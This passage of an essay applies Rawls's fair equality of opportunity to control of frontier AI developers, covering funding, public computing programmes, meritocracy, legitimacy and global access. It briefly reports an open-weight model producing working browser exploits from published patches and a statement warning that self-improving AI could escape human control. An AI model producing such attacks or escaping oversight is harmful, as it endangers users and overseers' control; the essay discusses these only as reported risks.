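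Differences in ability explain some of this gap. Among children who had attended New York City's public schools, Bell and colleagues found that mathematics scores at about age eight accounted for less than a third of the gap in later patenting between children from richer and poorer families. Children with top scores were much more likely than their classmates to become inventors, but mainly if their families were well off.

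Exposure to inventors seems to matter as well. Children who grew up in areas with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, often in the same field. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if women in their area did so, while the number of male inventors made no difference. Bell and colleagues calculated that the United States would have about four times as many inventors if women, members of minorities and children from low-income families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families.

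How far this violates Rawls's principle depends on how one reads its condition that people be equally willing to use their talents. A gifted child who has never met an engineer may never want to become one. On a narrow reading, that child has no complaint. On a wider reading, a fair chance to develop a talent includes a chance to find out what one could do with it. The narrow reading would excuse a society that kept poor people from applying for good positions by making sure they never heard of those positions.

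Patents are only a rough guide to who controls AI companies, and the children in the study were born in the early 1980s. But technical skill is one of the main routes to founding an AI developer, so unequal chances of acquiring that skill probably lead to unequal chances of founding one.

Founders then need investors. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists. More than 30% of their deals came through professional networks, 20% through other investors and 8% through companies they had already funded. The investors found almost 30% themselves. A founder without connections has to be noticed by investors or approach them directly, and only about 10% of deals began with a direct approach. This does not prove that the investors chose badly, since a referral can contain real information about a founder.

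*Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017) describes an experiment on a website that matches start-ups with investors. The researchers randomly varied the details in emails about each company. Information about the founding team made the average investor more likely to look further, but information about sales or existing backers did not. If AI investors behave the same way, people who have already worked at a leading developer, such as Murati and several of Anthropic's founders, have a great advantage.

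The chance to found a rival therefore depends partly on getting a job at an existing developer. An unfair hiring process at OpenAI or Google would reduce people's chances of working there and also of starting a company later.

Evidence is mixed on whether family wealth helps people start ordinary businesses. Blanchflower and Oswald (1998), in *What Makes an Entrepreneur?*, found that Britons who had received an inheritance or gift were more likely to be self-employed. But Hurst and Lusardi (2004), in *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship*, found that the chance of starting a business in the United States hardly rose with wealth except among the richest 5% of households. Most small firms need little capital, but an AI developer needs far more than almost any family has, so family wealth probably helps less by funding the company than by providing education, contacts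 and time to take risks.

### Public computing power

Governments can reduce the advantage of private capital by giving outsiders computing power. The largest new programme is in the European Union, where EuroHPC JU invited companies in July to build data centres from which the EU and member states will buy computing time (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* lists a maximum of seven sites and 18 participating countries. ERA Portal Austria (2026) puts the funding at up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. The whole public contribution, spread over several years, is similar to what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter.

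According to Holland High Tech, four of the seven European sites should each have at least 75,000 advanced chips and the other three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, had the computing power of 1,475,000 Nvidia H100 chips in late November 2026. If each European chip counts as one H100, 600,000 chips would have about 41% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The European sites will not open until about 2028, when the largest private site should have the computing power of about 3.7 million H100s. The same 600,000 chips would then have about 16% of that site's capacity.

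The United States launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. MeriTalk reports that it has supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners. The federal government is now funding a permanent operations centre, but GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* lists the centre's budget as up to $35 million over five years and notes that the money is not for buying infrastructure.

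NSF, the US science funding agency, announced that one partner, the cloud company Voltage Park, had promised NAIRR a million hours on H100 chips. Colossus 2 could do the same work in about 41 minutes (1,000,000 H100-hours ÷ 1,475,000 H100 equivalents).

NAIRR's total capacity is harder to establish. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a commercial blog post, gives it as about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion calculations per second, without stating how precise the calculations are. At the lower precision common in AI training, an H100 does almost a million billion calculations per second, so NAIRR would equal about 3,800 H100s, or about four for each of the roughly 900 teams that have used it. The higher precision common in scientific computing seems unlikely, because it would make NAIRR about twice as fast as El Capitan, the fastest US government supercomputer in 2025.

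Other countries have mid-sized programmes. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 H100-generation Nvidia chips. India had arranged subsidised access to about 38,000 chips of various kinds by late 2025.

| Resource | Approximate size in H100 equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 100% |
| Seven EU gigafactories at full planned size | 600,000 | 41% |
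| India's subsidised chips, 2025 | up to 38,000 | up to 2.6% |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 0.4% |
| NAIRR, at low precision | 3,800 | 0.3% |

Public programmes could, however, help outsiders without matching Colossus 2, by bringing a newcomer to the point where private investors take over. MiniMax's $141 million would buy 47 to 94 million chip-hours at the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume. Voltage Park's gift is only 1% to 2% of that. But a European site with 100,000 chips could supply 876 million chip-hours a year if it ran constantly, enough for 9 to 18 companies with MiniMax's budget.

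The European programme could realistically help new companies follow the frontier, while the American one mainly supports academic research. The European sites will also have to serve established firms, universities and public authorities. If officials award the computing time to applicants who already have a record of large projects, the programme will be unfair in the same way as private funding.

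### Competition law and open models

Competition authorities could protect newcomers by limiting the stakes that chip and cloud companies take in developers, or by requiring those suppliers to offer every customer similar terms. They have been cautious so far. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules.

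Even a successful policy of this kind would do more to increase the number of developers than to broaden the range of people who run them. If investors continue to prefer founders from a narrow circle, the leaders of new developers will come from that circle too. More competition would still reduce each company's power over the public, although it might also make developers hurry and take less care.

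Open release also makes entry cheaper, because a start-up can adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. But it spreads dangerous abilities too. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 per attack, by using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

People who download a model can run and change it without anyone's permission, which customers of Anthropic or OpenAI cannot do. But they gain no say over the developer. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it released the weights on 4 November, and it alone will decide whether to release the next model.

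## Talent, merit and rule by the ablest

Better schools, fairer investors and public computing power could in theory remove every class barrier to controlling a frontier AI developer. The ablest candidates would then get the positions, whatever their family background, which is all that fair equality of opportunity requires. But they would still have great power over everyone else because they were born cleverer, bolder or more persuasive, and Rawls thought nobody deserves such gifts.

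### The natural lottery

Rawls argued that being born talented is as much a matter of luck as being born rich. Anyone troubled by the influence of either on people's shares, he wrote, is "bound, on reflection, to be bothered by the influence of the other" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He thought hard work also depends partly on luck. Gomberg quotes his remark that the character people need to develop their abilities depends in good part on a fortunate family and upbringing, for which they can claim no credit.

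Rawls thought justice concerns what institutions do with the distribution of talent. He did not call the distribution itself unjust, since nobody arranged it. According to the encyclopedia, it can hardly be right to respond by giving everyone the same chance at every post, whatever their ability, because incompetent doctors would then be as likely as competent ones to have successful careers.

He therefore let talent affect who gets a position and used the difference principle to limit what talented people gain from it. A surgeon may earn more than a hospital porter if the higher pay attracts able people to surgery and the worst off benefit as a result. The surgeon's steady hands do not by themselves justify higher pay. Someone who wins a post under fair rules is entitled to it, as a runner who finishes first is entitled to the medal, but winning does not make someone a worthier person.

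### Young's satire and the callous meritocracy

People use "meritocracy" in two senses. In the selection sense, a society is meritocratic if it gives each post to the person who would do the job best. In the reward sense, it is meritocratic if it treats talented people as deserving more money, respect and power than others. Rawls accepted much of the selection sense and rejected the reward sense.

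The British sociologist Michael Young made the word "meritocracy" famous with a satire, *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958). Its narrator, a complacent scholar writing in the 2030s, describes how Britain learned to select people by intelligence plus effort. Schools find the clever children of manual workers and move them into the elite, so the working class loses the people who would have led it. The winners believe they have earned everything they have, while the losers, after test after test, can no longer blame a lack of opportunity. The state pays everyone the same basic income, but members of the elite receive their comforts as working expenses. In time, some of them want to pass their rank to their children. An uprising follows, and according to a closing footnote, the narrator died in it.

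Rawls cited Young when he answered the objection that fair opportunity leads to a "callous" meritocratic society. In such a society, equal opportunity means an equal chance to leave less fortunate people behind, and a technocratic elite lives apart from a poor majority with little culture of its own. Rawls thought the difference principle would prevent this. He also wanted schools to help less gifted people enjoy their society's culture and take part in its affairs, even if this did little for economic output.

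### The warrior society after its reforms

The example of the warrior society, whose open entrance test only well-fed children could pass, comes from a 1962 essay by the philosopher Bernard Williams. It can also help show what remains wrong once opportunity is fair.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hypothetical reforms in which the state feeds hungry children, offers scholarships to military academies and sends coaches to every village. Rich families still have horses and can hire fencing tutors, so the state provides equivalent help to everyone else. Eventually the strongest and quickest young people become warriors, whatever their parents' wealth.

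For a frail farmer's son, the reforms may have changed little. He still has no chance of joining the warriors, and he now takes orders from a blacksmith's daughter instead of a landowner's son.

Rawls's theory gives him two further complaints, neither of which depends on how the warriors won their places. If they keep most of the harvest, he can object under the difference principle. If they also govern, he can object under the first principle, as could the subjects of an autocrat chosen by open competition. If the warriors instead lived on modest pay and served under a government he could help vote out, the fair contest would seem unobjectionable. So whether a contest for a post is just depends heavily on how much power comes with the post and whether the losers can check that power.

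### Arneson's charge and the reply

Richard Arneson argued in his 1999 article that fair equality of opportunity is a compromise with meritocracy. If talent is as arbitrary as class, it is odd to protect talented people from the bad luck of being born poor while offering no similar protection to people born without talent.

Suppose two children from poor families need help, and society can afford to help only one. Ana is gifted, and good schooling would raise her eventual income from 50 to 90. Ben is not gifted, and the same spending would raise his income from 20 to 30. Equally gifted children of the rich reach 90, so Ana has a claim under fair equality of opportunity. Ben has no such claim if rich children with his abilities do just as badly. Yet Rawls would say that Ben doesn't deserve his limited gifts, just as Ana doesn't deserve to have poor parents.

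The usual reply distinguishes selecting people from rewarding them. Fair equality of opportunity governs how people come to fill posts but, according to the encyclopedia, leaves open how much advantage each post should carry. Society helps Ana so that a suitable person can fill a demanding job and she has a fair chance at it. The difference principle separately determines whether the job pays 90 or 40, based on how the pay affects Ben. A society could even select people strictly by ability and pay everyone the same.

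This reply works for money, but less well for the satisfaction of doing skilled and responsible work, which Taylor ranks above income. If Taylor is right, a society that selects by talent gives talented people the more important good, and taxing their salaries does not make up for it. So the more a defender of Rawls stresses the value of holding a position, the harder it seems to be to deny that selection by talent also rewards talent.

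### More able people than posts

Gomberg goes further and questions whether talent is scarce at all. He describes "the meritocrat's dream", a society whose jobs match its people's natural abilities, with a few people able to do complex work and many suited only to simple work. He thinks this match almost surely does not exist. For most of human history people lived in groups with little division of labour, and everyone needed complex skills and detailed knowledge of their surroundings, so it would be remarkable if evolution had produced people suited to be managers and cleaners in the right proportions.

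Rawls expected fair education to produce more trained people than there were top jobs, and he thought competition among them would keep top incomes down. Gomberg replies that a society with many more capable people than demanding jobs must either waste training or treat children unjustly. It can train all the capable people and leave qualified doctors drawing blood for a living, or it can discourage children from developing their abilities until their ambitions match the available jobs.

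Gomberg would change the division of labour so that everyone did a share of the routine work and everyone who had mastered a complex skill shared the complex work. No child would then grow up destined for routine work. He concludes that this is the only way to make prospects truly independent of class. The proposal would be expensive. If every surgeon spent half the week cleaning, a hospital would need twice as many surgeons for the same number of operations, and society would have to train the extra ones. A follower of Rawls could object that the worst off would bear much of that cost.

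Gomberg does not write about AI, and his solution would not create more of the positions that control it, since sharing out the cleaning at an AI developer does not add seats to its board. But if he is right that the ability to do complex work is widespread, few people in those positions can defend holding them by saying that nobody else could have done the job.

The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin doubts that making a contest fairer is the right aim. In *Bottlenecks* (2014), he compares the warrior society with one in which a single test at age sixteen decides every career. Such a test is a bottleneck, a narrow place people must pass through to reach many of the things they value. Tutoring poor children for the test makes the contest fairer, but everyone's childhood still revolves around it. Fishkin would rather open other routes, give people more kinds of success to aim for, and have many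 independent gatekeepers instead of one.

A seat on an AI developer's board is not a bottleneck in this sense, because hardly anyone needs one to live well. But the developer's model might become a bottleneck if people could not study, find work or start a business without it. The people who control the developer would then set the conditions for everyone else's plans. Fishkin's view, extended to this case, implies that several developers with different policies would do more for ordinary people than a perfectly fair contest to run a single dominant one.

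### Power that taxes cannot share out

Rawls relies heavily on taxes and transfers to protect against a callous meritocracy, but this protection is weaker when the positions at stake control advanced AI. Even if a state taxed the winners of a fair contest down to the average wage, they would still decide which models to build and who gets them first. Young's elite similarly held power while receiving the same basic income as everyone else.

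Rawls thought the difference principle also applied to how organisations divide authority, so it can forbid a hierarchy that does not help the worst off. But a government cannot redistribute authority the way it redistributes money. To share the decision on whether to release a model, it has to change who decides, for example by giving an elected body a veto. The political liberties, rather than the difference principle, govern that kind of change.

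Selection by ability also gives most people worse odds than an equal chance would. Suppose that in the imagined country with 40 controlling seats and a million willing candidates, 4,000 candidates are so able that no test can separate them. Each of them has a 1 in 100 chance of a seat, and the other 996,000 have none. If equally talented people are equally likely to be among the 4,000 whatever their class, the contest is fair in Rawls's sense. Yet 3,960 people who are as able as the winners end up subject to their decisions, and the winners cannot claim to have been the best candidates.

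A surgeon or a judge could say much the same, and few people find that troubling. But patients can often choose another surgeon, and litigants can appeal against a judge's ruling. The objection is therefore strongest against a developer that is well ahead of its rivals.

### The claim that careful developers should lead

The leaders of AI developers rarely claim to have won a fair contest. Anthropic claims merit for being careful. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company argued that some safety research is possible only on the most advanced models, and that it "requires an institution which can both work with large models and prioritize safety". In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should behave, the company argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

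The fullest statement comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His argument runs as follows:

1. The risks of AI depend on the choices of the people who build it.
2. A careful company can improve other companies' choices by publishing its safety methods, attracting talented staff who care about safety, and showing that careful practices are commercially possible.
3. This works better for the leading company, which can "pull others upward with more force".
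4. Careful people should therefore build advanced AI and try to stay near the front.

Amodei calls the process a "Race to the Top" and admits its drawback, that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. His main evidence comes from recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In his view, Anthropic's "track record validates the overall strategy".

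Step 1 is plausible, and the recruitment story is a believable example of step 2. But the story is an interested party's recollection, and it does not show that the improvements outweigh the acceleration. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without Anthropic. Fortune reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned because he thought OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. This is only one former employee's view, but he had worked at both companies.

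Outside reviewers do find differences between developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which supports the view that it matters who leads. But xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh, while Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. If carefulness justifies control and can change this quickly, it justifies control only while it lasts. Anthropic's founders, however, keep their majority of the votes whatever grade the company receives.

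Carefulness also has several parts, and people weigh them differently. The index's reviewers objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually dropped earlier bans on military uses. Suppose one developer scores 9 out of 10 for testing its models against catastrophic risks and 4 for restraint in military work, while another scores 6 and 8. If the two count equally, the second developer wins by 14 to 13. If testing counts three times as much, the first wins by 31 to 26. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that psychotherapists can help patients in several ways, so there may be no single answer to who is best qualified. This hardly matters for a psychotherapist, but choosing the weights for a company whose decisions affect everyone is a political decision.

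### Who may judge

Even if one developer really were the most careful, that would not entitle it to rule. Someone may know better than others what should be done, but that alone does not show that the others must accept that person's authority. The philosopher David Estlund calls this mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy. For example, being right about a patient's diet does not entitle a doctor to lock the patient's fridge.

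A competing principle is that people who take risky decisions about AI should seek authority for them that is as broad and legitimate as the circumstances allow. On this view, carefulness is a reason to give someone responsibility, but other people must decide to give it. However, a very large public may agree only on simple rules and may misunderstand a technical decision, so a company that tried to satisfy everyone could end up explaining less and less. A smaller group of informed judges can apply subtler standards, as auditors do, but the public has to be able to see how the judges work and who chose them.

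Anthropic has written a test of legitimacy that fits the principle quite well. In the constitution, it tells Claude to refuse to help any group gain power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself, and to ask three questions about an attempt to gain or use power:

- Do the people involved use methods widely recognised as fair, such as building better products or winning elections?
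- Do elections, courts, the press or other institutions provide a meaningful check on them?
- Do they act openly?

Anthropic wrote these questions for its model, so applying them to the company's own governance is an extrapolation. The company does well on the first, since it grew by selling products that people wanted. It does less well on the second, because courts and journalists can examine the founders' decisions but no outsider can vote them out. Its record on the third is mixed, because the founders published their voting arrangements but can rank their successors in a confidential list.

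In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's listing, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. They urge people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". *AISN #86*, an issue of the Center's newsletter, reported that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

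Most of these charges concern whether Anthropic is as careful as it claims, but the charge about amassing power would still count against the company even if it were very careful. Several of the signatories are moral and political philosophers, including Niko Kolodny, who has written at length about what is objectionable in being subordinate to other people. But the signatories don't propose in the statement who should have the power instead, or ask for an open contest for it.

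The coalition is a weak judge of merit. It includes campaigners for a pause in AI development and, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the accelerationist known as Beff Jezos, so its members would probably disagree about what a careful company should do. Some signatories run AI companies. Max Tegmark, a signatory, chairs the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the safety index. The charges may still be true, but the thousand critics selected themselves, as the seven founders did, and have no more authority than the founders to decide for the public.

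Rival companies are no better placed. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that Mistral responded to its failing grade by saying there is also a risk in a handful of companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". This is a good objection, but Mistral sells models that customers can run and modify themselves, so it gains if people accept the objection.

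Amodei (2026) does not ask the public to rely on his judgement alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but thinks the industry should not design its own supervision. Banks have supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator whom Anthropic invites could lose that access, and someone has to pay the evaluator's salary. Karpf has seen the company advertise junior jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply to Anthropic, while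 one who earns as much will probably be paid by people with a stake in the company.

Karpf's worry about pay would also apply to government inspectors, who rarely earn $400,000 either. But the law could guarantee their access, and a rule against moving straight to a company they had inspected would limit the temptation of higher pay. Public inspectors answer indirectly to voters. This gives them a better claim to decide whose carefulness counts than a developer, a rival or the signers of a petition has, even though the developer's engineers will usually know more about the model.

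## Nationality and equal opportunity across the world

Public inspectors answer only to voters in their own country, and most people whom a frontier model can affect live elsewhere. Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta have their headquarters in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have theirs in China. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's working paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). China has about 17%, so nearly four in five people live in neither country.

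Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity does not cover people in other countries. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he wrote that it is owed to "each citizen, regardless of class or origin". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people usually apply the ideal to one country at a time. Hardly anyone objects if Austrian universities admit only Austrians and Chinese universities admit only Chinese students. But a decision to release an AI model affects people in both countries, which may be a reason to let people from both compete for the position that makes it.

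A position's worldwide effects don't alone settle whether it should be open to people of every nationality. An American president's decisions on war and trade affect nearly everyone, yet few people think a Brazilian should be able to run for the office. The president acts for American citizens, who can vote the president out. Anthropic and OpenAI say they work for the benefit of humanity, and no electorate chooses their directors, so citizenship is not an obvious qualification for their boards. No author appears to have applied global equality of opportunity to the control of AI developers, so the applications below are extrapolations.

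### Whether nationality is like class

People do not choose their country of birth any more than they choose their parents. If that is why class should not decide people's prospects, it seems that nationality should not either. The political theorist Joseph Carens compares modern citizenship to feudal status. On this comparison, someone born in Canada is like a medieval noble, and most people born in Bangladesh are like peasants.

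In *Global Equality of Opportunity as an Institutional Standard of Distributive Justice*, Butt collects several versions of the principle of global equality of opportunity. Simon Caney requires that equally able and motivated people have equal opportunities to attain "the positions valued in every society". Darrel Moellendorf's version would make a child from rural Mozambique as likely as a Swiss banker's child to become a senior Swiss banker. In *Equality of Opportunity Globalized?*, Moellendorf derives the principle from equal respect for every person's autonomy.

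Butt also separates a formal version from a substantive one. The formal version requires employers to consider applicants of any nationality, which already conflicts with immigration laws that favour citizens for jobs. The substantive version requires comparable schooling and health care across countries, and therefore large transfers between them.

Many commentators think Rawls should have accepted some global principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, they find it inconsistent to condemn inherited privilege within a state while ignoring that people also inherit their membership in the state.

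The political theorist David Miller (2005) rejects this reasoning in *Against Global Egalitarianism*, where he points out that "morally arbitrary" has two meanings. It can mean that people are not responsible for a feature, or that the feature should not affect how others treat them. People born with a disability are not responsible for it, but almost everyone thinks it should affect their treatment, because they need more help. Someone who wants to ignore nationality therefore needs a reason beyond the fact that people are not responsible for it.

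Miller is right about the slogan. But for seats on an AI developer's board, the further reason is fairly easy to find, because a person's nationality is a poor guide to how well they would oversee a model. The main exception is access to military secrets.

### Comparing opportunities across cultures

Miller also doubts that anyone can say what equal opportunity means across the world. Moellendorf's version seems too strict to him, because some posts require membership in a particular society and a Mozambican child is less likely to speak German or French. He thinks it would be more reasonable to ask for equivalent opportunities, such as the same chance of running a bank somewhere, perhaps in Mozambique.

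But people then have to agree on what counts as equivalent. Miller imagines two villages, one with a football pitch and the other with a tennis court. The villages seem to offer equal opportunities because both have somewhere to play sport. If one village has only a school and the other only a church, hardly anyone would call their opportunities equal. Miller thinks these judgements rely on a shared culture, which the world as a whole lacks. If Iceland has better schools and Portugal has better beaches, there may be no answer to which country offers more. In 1987, the philosopher Bernard Boxill raised the related problem that cultures differ in what they count as success and in how strongly they encourage people to pursue it.

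Butt replies that people can recognise easy cases even when other cases are hard. A court can strike down a racist hiring decision without knowing who the best candidate was, and international institutions could likewise oppose obvious inequalities without aiming for exact equality. Migration provides some evidence about which inequalities are obvious. If far more people want to move from one country to another than in the other direction, the people with fewer opportunities have themselves judged that they would have more elsewhere.

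Miller's idea of equivalence works for banks but not for frontier AI. Mozambique has its own banks, but like most countries it has no frontier AI developer. Running another kind of large company may offer equivalent salary and prestige, but the head of a Mozambican bank does not make decisions that people in San Francisco have to live with.

### Self-determination

Countries' choices about schools, taxes and family policy change their citizens' opportunities. Miller argues that keeping opportunities equal everywhere would end national self-determination, because either a central authority would have to make nearly all of these choices or every country would have to admit anyone who wanted to come.

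Rawls gives an example of what self-determination allows. Two countries start with equal wealth. One saves and industrialises, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life, and after some decades the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be unacceptable to tax the first country to pay the second. He accepts a duty to assist poor societies, but it ends once they can maintain just or decent institutions.

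Butt answers that the children of the pastoral country did not choose the slower life. Many people accept that adults should bear the consequences of their own choices, but still want schools and health care to protect children from their parents' choices.

Even if Rawls is right about the two countries, his example concerns wealth, and nothing the industrial country does endangers the pastoral one. If the industrial country built a technology whose accidents could cross the border, the pastoral country could object without asking for money. Rawls and Miller both leave room for this complaint. Rawls holds that inequality between peoples is unjust when it has unjust effects on the relations between them, and Miller thinks the best reason to worry about global inequality is that rich countries can turn their wealth into power over others. However, their arguments support giving weaker countries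 more influence, not giving individual foreigners a chance to hold the positions that control the technology.

Self-determination is a weak objection to opening a few dozen seats to foreigners, because a government that gave visas to foreign directors would not have to change its schools, taxes or general immigration policy.

### Cooperation, impact and coercion

Some philosophers think people owe one another equality only if they stand in a particular relationship. In *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, Abizadeh (2007) finds three such relationships in interpretations of Rawls's basic structure and argues that all three extend across the world.

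Rawls described the basic structure as the institutions that set the terms of social cooperation. Since no world government sets such terms, some of his followers conclude that distributive justice applies only within states. Abizadeh replies that these institutions are a means of making people's dealings fair. If people deal with one another without them, justice requires creating them. Otherwise, no arrangement could be criticized as unjust if it lacked such institutions.

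Frontier AI easily meets this condition. Taiwanese factories make the chips with Dutch machines, workers in Kenya and elsewhere have labelled training data, and customers live all over the world. Cooperation supports a claim to fair terms for everyone in the supply chain, but it gives no special reason to open the boards of AI developers, since the coffee trade meets the same condition.

**Pervasive impact.** Rawls also stressed the basic structure because it deeply affects people's chances in life. Abizadeh thinks it is wildly implausible that these effects stop at national borders. He describes two societies that have no dealings with each other, although one pollutes the air or water the other depends on. Similarly, a model that helps criminals attack a hospital harms patients who have never used AI. This ground fits release decisions best, and it becomes stronger as models become more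 capable. Still, being harmed more obviously gives people a claim to protection, or to some say in the decision, than a claim to compete for the job of making it.

The philosopher Michael Blake argues that states owe economic equality only to people they coerce, because coercion violates autonomy and so needs special justification. Abizadeh answers that states also coerce foreigners by using force to keep them out. An AI developer does not coerce anyone in this sense, but a government does when it turns away a would-be engineer at the border or stops a foreign founder from buying chips. The coercion argument therefore applies better to visa and export rules than to company boards.

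Thomas Nagel thinks citizens have a special claim against arbitrary inequalities because they are both subject to their society's laws and jointly responsible for them. This condition would exclude foreigners, since those at the border are not asked to accept the laws that keep them out. According to a passage in Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a state therefore only has to show that its policies do not violate foreigners' basic human rights.

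Abizadeh calls Nagel's condition perverse, because under it a tyrant who ruled by pure force, without claiming to act for anyone, would owe his subjects less than a ruler who claimed to act for them. Pomona College's notes record a similar worry about monarchies. If the condition applied to AI developers, a company that gave the public no say would owe the public less than one that consulted it. This is a serious problem for Nagel's view, though his followers could say that he meant the condition only for states.

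Even if Nagel is right, closed control of AI can still be unjust. Americans without a fair chance at positions of control in American companies could complain under Rawls's original principle, though people abroad could not.

### Rules on nationality, investment and exports

American law generally lets foreigners start companies, buy shares and sit on boards. The main restrictions exist for national security reasons. The government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, and a company that does classified work must fill certain senior posts with people who hold them. Bostrom notes that defence contractors also face limits on the technical information they can share with foreign nationals. These rules will matter more for AI developers if they do more military work.

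The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can block a foreigner from acquiring a controlling stake in a US company, and sometimes a large minority stake, or approve the purchase on condition that the investor gives up some voting rights. Since 2018 it has also been able to review smaller investments in sensitive technology if they come with a seat on the board. So foreign investors may find it easier to get a share of a company's profits than a say in how it is run.

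Export controls make it harder to found a rival AI company abroad. US-led restrictions on China cover advanced chips and the machines that make them (Chan 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips going to most of the world, including Nigeria. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply.

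China's ministries have also proposed new controls, in a draft published on 16 October 2026 that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. The prohibited exports would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. According to Chan, the restricted exports could include models with 2 trillion parameters or more, a size that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeds.

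The draft covers running restricted models overseas but not using them through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A start-up in Lagos could therefore send requests to such a model on a server in China, but it could not freely run its own copy, so it would depend on the developer's decisions about price and access.

These rules have not kept immigrants out of the most powerful positions. Eleven people hold the founders' votes at Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and at least four of them come from abroad. Elon Musk comes from South Africa, Sergey Brin from the Soviet Union, Jack Clark from Britain and Christopher Olah from Canada. In 2023 the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, found that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 leading American AI companies.

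This is good evidence that foreign birth alone does not disqualify anyone. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because it includes only the people who managed to get in. None of the four founders came from one of the world's poorest countries, and Brin arrived as a child.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom proposes sharing AI across borders through the stock market. In his open global investment model, one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence, people and governments worldwide can buy shares, and the host government regulates the companies but promises not to seize them. He suggests a high limit, such as 20%, on any single country's stake. He thinks rival governments that own part of the leading company would have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

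Bostrom mainly compares open investment with a project owned by the US government. Such a project would exclude 95.8% of humanity even if American citizens controlled it democratically. He measures the difference with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly more equal by this measure.

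That estimate applies better to profits than to control. In one version of the model, everyone can buy shares with one vote, while shares with ten votes go only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. Founders and other key parties could receive shares with 1,000 votes each. If all the other shares had one vote, those holders would need only about 0.1% of the company to control it. Bostrom says the numbers are illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely.

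Suppose Anthropic's seven founders have 50.1% of the votes and the other 49.9% are spread in the same way as the world's shareholdings, which have a Gini coefficient of 0.91. The Gini coefficient for votes is then 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91), or about 0.96. By this measure, Anthropic would be as unequal as the national project, but American citizens could vote out the national project's leaders.

Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, but argues that they would have even less under the realistic alternatives, and that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them. But the price is a large obstacle. Anthropic's shares cost $83 each at its listing, roughly the average Nigerian's monthly income. If each of Nigeria's 230 million people had bought one, they would have spent about $19 billion and owned about 1.4% of the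 company, and they could not have outvoted the founders.

With one vote per share, investors could elect anyone, so the seats would be open to candidates of any nationality, as they are not now. However, votes would still depend on wealth, the kind of advantage that fair equality of opportunity is meant to remove. Bostrom's model would spread the profits of AI more widely than a national project would, but it would not by itself give people a fair chance at the controlling seats.

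### Two people born in Lagos and San Francisco

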